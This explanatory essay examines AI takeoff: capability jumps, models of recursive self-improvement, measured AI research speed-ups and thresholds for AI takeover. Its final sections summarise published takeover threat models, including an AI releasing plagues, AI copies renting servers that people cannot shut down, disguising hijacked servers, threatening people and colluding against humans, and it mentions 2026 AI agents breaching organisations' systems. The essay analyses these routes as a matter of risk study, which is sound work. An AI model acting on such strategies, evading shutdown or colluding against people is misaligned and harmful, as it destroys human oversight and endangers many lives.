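ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in leading models' capabilities. With the better harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. Its researchers instead saw a nearly on-off pattern, in which a model that understands a game's rules usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. This pattern is some evidence that ability has thresholds. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that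 success in them amounts to human-level general intelligence.

### Hacking and robots

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had been tracking how quickly AI was improving at hacking tasks. In 2026 it found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, exceeded the earlier trend. This could be a one-off gain or the start of a faster trend, and results from later models are needed to tell which. The finding also doesn't show what Anthropic changed to produce the improvement.

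Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after the model appeared, and takes it as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. The number of disclosures also depends on how many people are looking for flaws and how quickly they report them, so it isn't a direct measure of ability. Still, the spike is some evidence of an effect outside the laboratory, and there is no such evidence for the ARC-AGI-3 result. A faster way to find flaws in widely used software could also be dangerous without any improvement in general ability, like the fast factoring program that a commenter imagined in 2010.

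A newer example comes from robotics. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 64.9%, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported in November 2026. Programming improved much less, from 56.3% to 69.9% on the FrontierSWE v2 benchmark. Anthropic had not set out to train the model on some of the robot tasks, so the ability seems to have appeared partly as a by-product. The gain may also have been building up unnoticed until the model was good enough to complete the tasks.

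Performance in ordinary work is weaker evidence of a jump. In November, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own staff. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### When the measure makes the jump

Some of these jumps look sudden mainly because of how people measure ability. For each benchmark, Epoch AI publishes a curve that converts a model's score on Epoch's general index into an expected score on that benchmark. The curves are S-shaped, with most of the change in the middle, because models far below that point fail nearly everything and models far above it pass nearly everything. If the middle section is steep, a small gain in ability produces a big gain in score.

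The formula behind such a curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the ability at which it scores 50%, and a sets how steep the curve is. Take a benchmark with an a of 0.5, and suppose that a model gains 4.7 points of ability, the size of the step that came with reasoning models. If the gain is centred on b, the score leaps from 24% to 76%. A model that starts ten points below b goes from 0.7% to about 7%, and one that starts ten points above it goes from 99.3% to 99.9%. The underlying gain is the same each time.

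Something like this probably happened with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. On the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, nearly twenty times as much, which would have looked like a sudden new ability to someone watching only that benchmark. But the two models are only 2.4 points apart on Epoch's index, an ordinary improvement equal to about two months of progress at the recent rate.

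*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps in capability result from how the models are scored. Researchers had reported that language models suddenly acquire abilities such as arithmetic as they get larger, but they often gave a model credit only if its whole answer was right. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much of each answer was wrong, many of the jumps became smooth curves. Smaller models had also been improving with size, but not enough to get whole answers right.

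The leaps still matter. A bank can't use a sum with only most of its digits correct, and an attack on a computer network either succeeds or fails. As with the 50-step task, people may care only about complete success, and in that case the sudden rise in the score reflects a real change in what the system can be used for. The smooth curve is more useful for prediction, because it can show the change coming.

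The argument therefore weakens claims that nobody could have foreseen a jump, but it is much weaker evidence that a jump would be safe. Conversely, an index that averages dozens of benchmarks can hide a leap in one dangerous skill, because the index jumps only if many scores rise together.

### How often other technologies have jumped

The AI Impacts study of technological trends measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years. On the same scale, the jump that came with reasoning models was less than one year. But AI was already improving much faster than most of the technologies in the study, so a year of AI progress can matter more than a decade of progress in bridge building.

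The choice of measure also affected the study's results. The first nuclear weapons were one of its ten large jumps, because the increase in explosive power per kilogram equalled thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first bombs were extremely expensive. Which measure matters more depends on the decision being made, such as planning a single raid or setting a national budget.

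That makes it hard to turn the study into a probability for AI. The estimates of 24% and 5% that readers drew from it are for a large jump on some measure of a technology, and most technologies can be measured in several ways. But the one-jump view requires a jump in general ability, or in a narrower ability that is enough to overpower people. Almost none of the ten cases gave anyone that kind of advantage. The atomic bomb came closest, but the United States had a monopoly for only four years and did not use it to take over the world.

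## Would automating AI research give one boost or lasting acceleration?

Even if AI took over all the work of AI researchers, progress could later slow down. At first, a company with a huge AI workforce would improve its software much faster than its human staff had done. But each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. If the work gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows, the boost fades. Each improvement arrives sooner than the last, and helps speed up the next, only if the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder. On the one-jump view, the initial boost is enough for a fast takeoff if it is big enough.

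Good argued in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automatable AI research from self-sustaining acceleration. It defines AI research as automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as people's at the same cost. It calls acceleration self-sustaining only if progress keeps speeding up without added staff or hardware from outside. A company's AI research could therefore become automatable without its acceleration ever becoming self-sustaining.

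Progress can speed up even as each improvement takes more work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that writing, printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and saved them from repeating what others had done. Improvements come faster in calendar time when such gains outweigh the extra work.

### The returns parameter

The standard way to compare the two effects is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. Then

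improvement per year = c × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the gain from parallel effort. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

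With a fixed human staff, this rate falls as A rises, so companies have to keep hiring to maintain the pace. Now suppose AI does the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The returns parameter, r, is λ divided by β, so the threshold is r = 1. This parameter is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It plays the same role as k in Fermi's reactor. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity.)

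The difference between the two exponents determines how much growth speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last when β is 1, and 13% less time when β is 0.5.

### A boost that fades

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so r is 0.7. Suppose also that software efficiency, A, tripled every year before automation, and that automation initially makes it grow five times as fast. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If A starts at 1, its growth rate is 5 × A^(−0.3) times the old rate. Growth returns to the old rate when A reaches 5^(1/0.3), or about 214.

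That takes about 2.4 years, compared with 4.9 at the old pace. Most of the benefit comes early. Efficiency rises 26-fold in the first year and about fivefold in the second, and after seven months progress is half as fast as it was at the start. Although r is well below 1, the first year still brings as much progress as nearly three years at the old pace.

After 2.4 years, growth would fall below the old rate, because companies had sustained that rate by adding staff and hardware every year, and in this example they have stopped. About eight years after automation, the software would be no better than if the old trend had continued. In practice companies would presumably keep buying hardware, so the boost would fade more slowly.

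Changing only β gives very different results. The table shows how many times more efficient the software becomes in each case.

| Months after automation | Old pace | r = 0.7 (β = 1) | r = 1 (β = 0.7) | r = 1.4 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 7.4 | 16 | 54 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 15 | 62 | 5,900 |
| 12 | 3 | 26 | 243 | infinite since month 11 |

The infinity is an artefact of treating improvement as continuous, as Ord's work on generation time shows. The table's first row is more useful because it shows that after three months the three cases look much alike, and all are far above the old pace. People measure AI progress so roughly that they might not be able to tell a boost that will fade from one that won't until the difference is already large.

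### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, is the most detailed attempt to estimate the relevant numbers. In its scenario, AI replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Hardware stays fixed from then on.

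Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become 2 to 32 times faster at first, with a median of 8. When asked directly, five researchers gave answers that imply about a tenfold speed-up in software. Their answers about separate sources of speed, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, imply a 28-fold speed-up. A simple economic formula gave 15-fold. The median of 8 is lower than all three estimates, partly because earlier and weaker AI systems may already have made the easy improvements.

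Their median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60% chance that it is above 1. They reached it by starting from one measurement and adjusting it five times:

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Measured in computer vision, where efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
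| Hardware for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer find easy improvements that work only on bigger hardware | 1.7 |
| The easiest ideas will have gone by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment matters most. It doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the final estimate would be about 0.6. As a check, Forethought also estimated r using only gains in how efficiently models run, not gains in capability, and still got 1 to 2. But that estimate leaves out the three downward adjustments at the end of the table. On this evidence, r could easily be above or below 1.

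How far software can improve before it reaches its limits is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first such AI will take 10²⁸ operations, compared with about 10²⁴ for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Matching human learning would then reduce training compute by a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. They widen this to a range of two to six, then add another four to ten orders of magnitude for learning more efficiently than people do. Human experts, for example, spend only a small part of their lives studying anything relevant to their jobs, and they rarely learn from the best possible material.

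That makes 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in total, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. The middle value is 11 orders of magnitude, a hundred billionfold. The largest historical gain in training efficiency they could find was about a hundredfold over three years. They call this part of the estimate guesswork, and it is hard to see what evidence would narrow it much.

From thousands of simulations with these ranges, they get the following chances:

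| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to hardware, so three years of overall AI progress is equivalent to six years of software progress. Fitting thirty years of overall progress into one year would take either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a radically new kind of AI.

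A big enough boost can produce three years of progress in one year even while it fades, so the 60% in the first row is not the chance of lasting acceleration. In the worked example, if r stayed at 0.7 but the initial speed-up were nineteenfold instead of fivefold, the first year would contain six years of software progress.

Forethought's median case is also closer to a one-off boost than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. In the simulations, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero when software hits its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, after about a 70-fold gain in training efficiency if we use the middle figure for the total distance. Until then, each doubling of software adds at most about 3.5% to the pace of progress. Most of the speed therefore comes from the initial eightfold boost, with fairly little from the feedback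 loop.

Other forecasters disagree with these parameters in both directions. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would go beyond a single tenfold improvement. The supplement to *AI 2027* forecasts a faster explosion, and Forethought's simulations give only about a 20% chance of one faster than the supplement's median scenario.

Another weakness is that the simulations start with full automation and ignore any earlier speed-up. To address this, Davidson and Houlden ran a version in which the boost builds up over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from about 20% to about 30%. But they also gave that version a higher r and more distant limits, so the rise doesn't show that a gradual start makes an explosion bigger.

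### Do experiments need more hardware?

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development hardware in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, a vast AI workforce would spend much of its time waiting for results.

Forethought allows for this by giving labour and hardware equal weight in research. Its returns parameter, r, is λ × α / β, where α is the weight of labour. With λ at 0.6, α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, r is 1.2. Critics dispute the assumption that α stays at 0.5 however abundant labour becomes. If the two inputs can't easily replace each other, α falls as labour grows, because the shortage of hardware matters more.

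Under the formula used earlier for the effect of extra copies, multiplying labour by 900 cuts α from 0.5 to about 0.2 if the weights start equal and the parameter is −0.2. If Forethought's other numbers are right, r then drops from 1.2 to about 0.5, so growth slows down from the start. But under the same formula, progress still becomes about ten times faster when the AI workforce arrives. A shortage of hardware could therefore prevent lasting acceleration but leave most of the initial boost intact, as the one-jump view describes.

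There is little evidence on how much having less hardware would slow AI research. *AI 2027* asked researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their computing power, and they expected to make progress about 40% more slowly. If hardware had half the weight in research progress, the slowdown would be about 68%. Their answers suggest that Forethought may have given hardware too much weight, but they were guessing about a tenfold cut, and an AI workforce of the size Forethought imagines would have far less hardware per researcher than that.

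Davidson and Houlden also argue that the most valuable experiments are about as big as the training run for a leading model. Companies have bought much more hardware, but they have also trained much bigger models, so they can't run many more of these experiments than before. Software has still improved quickly, so that progress can't have required a growing number of large experiments. This doesn't settle whether their size matters.

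Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace hardware from how research changed as the price of each changed, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or at least asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the hardware or both. In their review of the data, they found no AI company that had published such a comparison.

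Hardware may also limit what a good algorithm is worth once someone has found it. Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues indicates that much of the past progress in algorithms helped large models far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. If AI researchers then make the algorithms a hundred times better and T stays at 100, C is still 10,000. But when someone builds a cluster ten times as large, C leaps to 1,000,000, ten times higher than the old algorithms would have reached on it. The gain from automated research would then arrive suddenly, with the new hardware.

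Reality is presumably less extreme, but this case is still a reason to be cautious about r. Past estimates of software progress come from years when hardware was growing quickly, and some of the apparent software improvement may have depended on that growth. Forethought tries to correct for this with its deduction for fixed hardware.

The supply of hardware will grow too. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and more chips make AI more capable. The world's stock of AI computing power is already growing about 3.3-fold a year. This loop could turn a boost that would otherwise fade into lasting growth, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower than the software loop because it requires building factories and power stations.

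### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best recent measurement is METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and had access to staff and unreleased results. The Argentine newspaper Diario Popular reports in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* that METR compared the recent pace of improvement in Anthropic's models with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The statistical interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but METR judges that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, and found that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

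These numbers are more credible than a company's own, though outsiders can't check them properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could accelerate further.

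A speed-up of 1.9 is weak evidence about whether r is above or below 1, because Anthropic is still handing over more of its research to AI each month. The boost from doing so is still growing, so progress would accelerate during this period even if r were 0.7. If progress keeps accelerating once there is little left to hand over, without faster growth in hardware or staff, the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

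According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. It rated work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. "Leads" is AL4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, meaning AI did at least large parts of it under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

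All of this is self-reported, and it measures delegation rather than speed. A company can let AI lead a quarter of its work and still wait for people to decide what to try next. The two measures are therefore reasonably consistent, even though the work led by AI rose 26-fold while the pace only doubled. The first figure alone could suggest a much larger speedup.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks show what AI systems can do, but not how much they speed up AI development. In 2024, AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the papers in one such benchmark, and fifteen months later they had mastered it. Anthropic argues that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside the companies. It reports that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. However, lines of code are a poor measure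 of research, and the eightfold increase is far above METR's estimate of the gain in pace.

OpenAI's evidence is similar. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, it claimed that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Such a system could provide a large boost, but it couldn't improve itself repeatedly without people, because someone still has to choose the tasks.

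The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from the post showing the dollar value of the AI that the median OpenAI researcher used per day. It rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Willison guessed that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. However, researchers could spend four times as much on AI without learning four times as much from it.

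### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong the loop has to be. They multiply three numbers, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the extra research effort that companies get from a more capable model
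- the extra capability that comes from more efficient software.

They set the first number at 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They set the third at 6.5, the number of points the Epoch Capabilities Index rises when effective compute grows about 2.7-fold. The second number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index must make research more than about 15% more productive.

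Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, below the threshold of 15%, which would have required them to become about eleven times as productive. Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because engineers' time is only one input to research.

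The result depends heavily on how fast software efficiency and research effort are growing. One recent estimate is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

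An average over 16 points can also hide a change in the effect. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would have been 17% per point for those eight. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough, but is getting stronger and could soon pass the threshold. In METR (2026), a research note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. That caution seems about right. The calculation is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for determining whether AI has passed the threshold.

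Cunningham and colleagues also explain why a loop could pass the threshold and then fall back. If training needs two processes and AI can improve only one, progress stalls until AI learns to improve the other, as with the partly improvable algorithm in Thorstad's argument. A process may also be close to its limit already. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip. They call the result a growth spurt, and think such spurts are likely because AI is better at some parts of research than at others.

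Acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at optimising algorithms but much more slowly at work that is hard to score. The software loop would continue, because it needs only skill at optimising algorithms, but the effect outside AI companies would be modest. A narrow system might still discover something that helps with all kinds of work, such as a way to learn from very few examples.

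### Low-hanging fruit and friction

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot is valuable in a full orchard because it quickly picks the low apples, but it may not be able to reach the top of the trees. Similarly, the agent quickly finds the easy improvements but may not be able to find the harder ones, so an early burst of AI discoveries is weak evidence about how long the discoveries will continue.

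METR tested this using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The technology news site The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. If that rate held, the whole gain took about 5,600 hours, or almost three years of one person's full-time work. METR then gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The models made only small contributions.

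Starting from record number 78 is a severe test because people had already found the easy improvements. It is also the relevant test, since a company that automates its research will start from software that its own experts have been improving for years.

Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, expects several kinds of friction to keep progress "more linear than exponential". In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, he accepts that AI is already improving AI but argues that each round loses too much for a fast takeoff. One reason is that AI is good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. He recalls that during his doctorate, a field called AutoML promised to automate the design of neural networks, but it never changed his job.

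Lambert also expects little gain from adding ever more agents. A researcher who goes from writing code by hand to managing three or four agents gains a great deal. Some people can use 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks every day. In the model's terms, λ would be very low at that scale. AI managers might do better than people, but he thinks they would run into the same problem, because similar models tend to have similar ideas.

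Finally, he argues that company politics will slow the loop, because people decide who gets computing power and no company is likely to give AI unsupervised control of billions of dollars' worth of hardware. This is less reassuring than his technical points, because a company that feared losing to a competitor could quickly change its mind.

Lambert sees AI progress as a series of separate gains that each feel exponential at first and then level off. Bigger models brought one in 2023, reasoning models brought another by 2025, and he expects AI-assisted research to bring the next. He doubts that AI-assisted research will produce the new kind of idea needed for the gain after that. But he thinks the present gain could lead to AI that can replace most remote workers, which he calls an incredible milestone. So he rejects a fast takeoff because he doesn't expect self-improvement to keep repeating,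 though he accepts that a single round might have enormous effects.

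## How large an advantage would threaten human control?

People might still be able to switch off even an AI that could replace most remote workers. Whether one jump in capability is enough for a dangerous takeoff depends on what the AI would have to do with it. Writers have set that threshold at very different levels, from causing a catastrophe to defeating everyone else on Earth at once.

### From catastrophe to world domination

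The usual threshold is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". An AI has one if its technology and other strengths are enough for it "to achieve complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition, since technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the winner has to stay safe from everyone else's later attacks.

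In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) proposed a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage". An AI has one if it could seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill at least ten million people. An AI that killed hundreds of millions but was destroyed in the process would meet this threshold without dominating anyone. The disaster might also weaken the institutions that people would need to deal with the next dangerous AI.

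Matthew Barnett, who doubts that a fast takeoff will happen, set a much higher threshold in 2023. He defined "foom" as a single AI, or a group of AIs acting together, quickly becoming much more powerful than the rest of civilisation combined while people are still mostly in charge. "Much more powerful" means it could easily win a direct conflict with everyone else, at little risk to itself. "Quickly" means others don't notice in time or can't do anything about it.

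Very few one-off gains would be large enough to threaten human control. Barnett thinks an AI would fall short even if it were as far ahead of the best human researchers as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3. A technology that could defeat the rest of the world, such as advanced nanotechnology, depends on many earlier tools, and an AI working alone would have to invent and test all of them. He compares this to one person in 1950 trying to make the microprocessors of 2023. He thinks foom would require effective compute to grow more than 10,000-fold within a year. The sudden jump of two years' progress that Greenblatt considered plausible but unlikely is equivalent to about a 400-fold increase.

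However, people could lose control without anything Barnett would call foom. Companies and governments could gradually hand their decisions to AI because it makes better ones, without any system having to defeat the rest of civilisation. Barnett expects AI to displace people from positions of power before any system can foom. His argument is a good reason to doubt one kind of takeover, but it gives little reassurance that people will keep control.

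### A small edge in one skill

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala (2016) says that to dominate the world, an AI would have to be better at some form of attack than people are at defending against it. A vastly superhuman AI would presumably meet that condition, but a weaker one might too. In his example, an AI has an overwhelming advantage in biological warfare but only moderate skill in logistics and production. It releases deadly plagues, then uses legally purchased drone factories to take over what people have abandoned.

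A small advantage could be enough if attacking is easier than defending. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that defenders have to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. But Schneier also says that society has usually won so far, because attackers couldn't do enough damage to destroy it. So one successful attack could cause a catastrophe without bringing the attacker close to domination.

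The AI would also need a way to keep running after it took over. If it runs on electricity from power stations that people operate, it can't destroy civilisation without destroying itself. This protection will weaken as people automate more of their infrastructure, and it may fail if the AI expects people to shut it down anyway. Taking over would probably require more skill if the AI's goal were to make living people happy, because it would have to avoid killing many of them. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could use any method that worked.

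Sotala later called the skills that could make an AI this dangerous "crucial capabilities", and listed hacking and social manipulation as well as biological warfare. The level of skill needed depends on how good the defences are. Access can matter more than skill, since a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

In 2026, AI agents that were not superintelligent broke into the systems of real organisations. The breaches show that an AI with strong skills in one area can gain unauthorised access and cause harm. They don't show that an AI could keep what it had seized once people responded, and the harm was far below Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths.

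In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, Alex Mennen (2017) saw no strong reason to expect an intelligence explosion to start before an AI gained a decisive advantage. An explosion starts when an AI becomes sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI, while a decisive advantage requires an AI to be sufficiently better than humanity at getting its way in the world. Some tasks are far harder for AI than others, and building AI might have turned out to be one of the hardest.

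That looks less likely now that AI does a large share of the work at companies such as Anthropic. The first contest is also against only a small profession, while the second is against everyone. But Mennen gives another reason a takeover might come without an intelligence explosion. An AI that couldn't make sure its successor would share its goals might decide not to build one. It would then have to rely on the abilities it already had, no matter how well it could have improved on them.

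Mennen accepts that such an AI would have a smaller advantage over people, so its attempt to take over would be more likely to fail. Gaining the advantage would probably also take longer, so several AIs might gain an advantage over people without any of them gaining one over the others.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs could defeat humanity even if none of them were cleverer than a skilled person. In his example, the first human-level AI is built in about 2036. The computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and soon number in the billions.

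This estimate depends heavily on how much more computing power the system takes to train than to run. With the earlier figures for a newly trained system (10²⁷ operations to train it and 10¹⁵ operations a second to run each copy), the same calculation gives only about 32,000 copies running for a year. That is comparable to the workforce of a large company rather than the population of a large country, though the copies could still earn money and expand.

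Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it. He leaves the reasons to another essay because he first wants to show that such an attempt could succeed. The AIs would need servers that people couldn't easily shut down. They might persuade or threaten people into renting some for them, or take over a company's servers while making sure the servers still seem to be doing their normal work.

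Many companies and governments will have AI, but Karnofsky argues that their AIs won't keep one another in check if they cooperate against people, because what matters then is the AIs' total strength. Such cooperation is plausible among copies of one model, but it is less clear why AIs with different developers and goals would side with one another instead of with their owners. If they didn't, people could use some AIs to defend themselves against the rest.

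### Cortés and his allies

In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that a small force can take over a large region quickly without being far superior. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and a few cannons. Two years later he had conquered the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro attacked the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

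Kokotajlo thinks these men succeeded because they had somewhat better technology and were more skilled at strategy and diplomacy, partly from their own or their countrymen's experience of doing this kind of thing before. An AI might gain a similar advantage from intelligence instead of experience. He cautions that he isn't a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

Some readers objected that European diseases explain much of the conquistadors' success in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had gained and lost control of the Aztec capital, that it also struck his allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. After reading three history books on the subject, he stood by his conclusions.

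Cortés's allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. In the final assault on the capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spanish made up about 1% of his army at most. This is much better evidence that a small group can come to lead one side of a war than that it can defeat everybody. Kokotajlo draws a similar lesson for AI, imagining that people with AI advisers defeat people without them and that the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

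The Aztecs also had very little time to acquire Spanish weapons and learn to use them. In the 1850s Japan faced Western powers with far better technology, but it had decades to modernise its army and economy, and it kept its independence.

The four arguments for a low threshold therefore rely on different assumptions:

| Route to power | Numbers | Cooperation | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edge in one form of attack | One AI may be enough | Little or none | Means to attack, and to survive without people |
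| Takeover without an intelligence explosion | One AI or several | Not essential | Access to a weakness that people have missed, or to materials for building machines |
| A huge population of human-level AIs | Enough to rival humanity | AIs work together against people | Servers that people can't shut down |
| A conquest like that of Cortés | A small force | People join the AI's side | Few at first, then those of its allies |

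### Why the threshold may be high

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that people owe their power to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the world using technology, trade and banking that he didn't invent.

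By the same reasoning, an AI twice as clever as any person wouldn't have technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace therefore thinks a single AI somewhat better than a person is very unlikely to produce on its own new weapons that a whole society couldn't.

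An AI's power would also depend on what people let it do. If it can't own property or hold office, and its earnings go to its owner, it may do excellent work for years without gaining much power. Grace accepts that AIs will probably be better than people at absorbing information and working together. But a clever newcomer whom nobody trusts can still have less influence than a mediocre official.

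An AI might gain control by working through an institution that already has power. Christiano accepts that a major country could pull ahead in technology and win a war, but he doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't need to fight a government if it could gain control through lobbying and persuasion, and that AIs might already have taken over the company. Such an AI might not need to escape. Sotala imagines one that officially only advises a company but has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by ignoring it.

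Grace also points out that people will have AI tools. An AI artist in 2022 would have worked much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human using the image generators of 2022. So comparing future AI with unaided people exaggerates its advantage. She expects independent AI systems to have the largest advantage when events move quickly, because a person has no time to consult a tool. On a large scientific project, stopping to use a tool adds little delay.

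Grace and Karnofsky both think the total amount of AI labour matters. Grace says AIs slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while AIs as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. She is less willing than Karnofsky to assume that AIs would use their abilities to seize power, since most AI labour might go into tasks people assign, leaving only a tiny part for the AIs' own plans. Overall, she considers the danger a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

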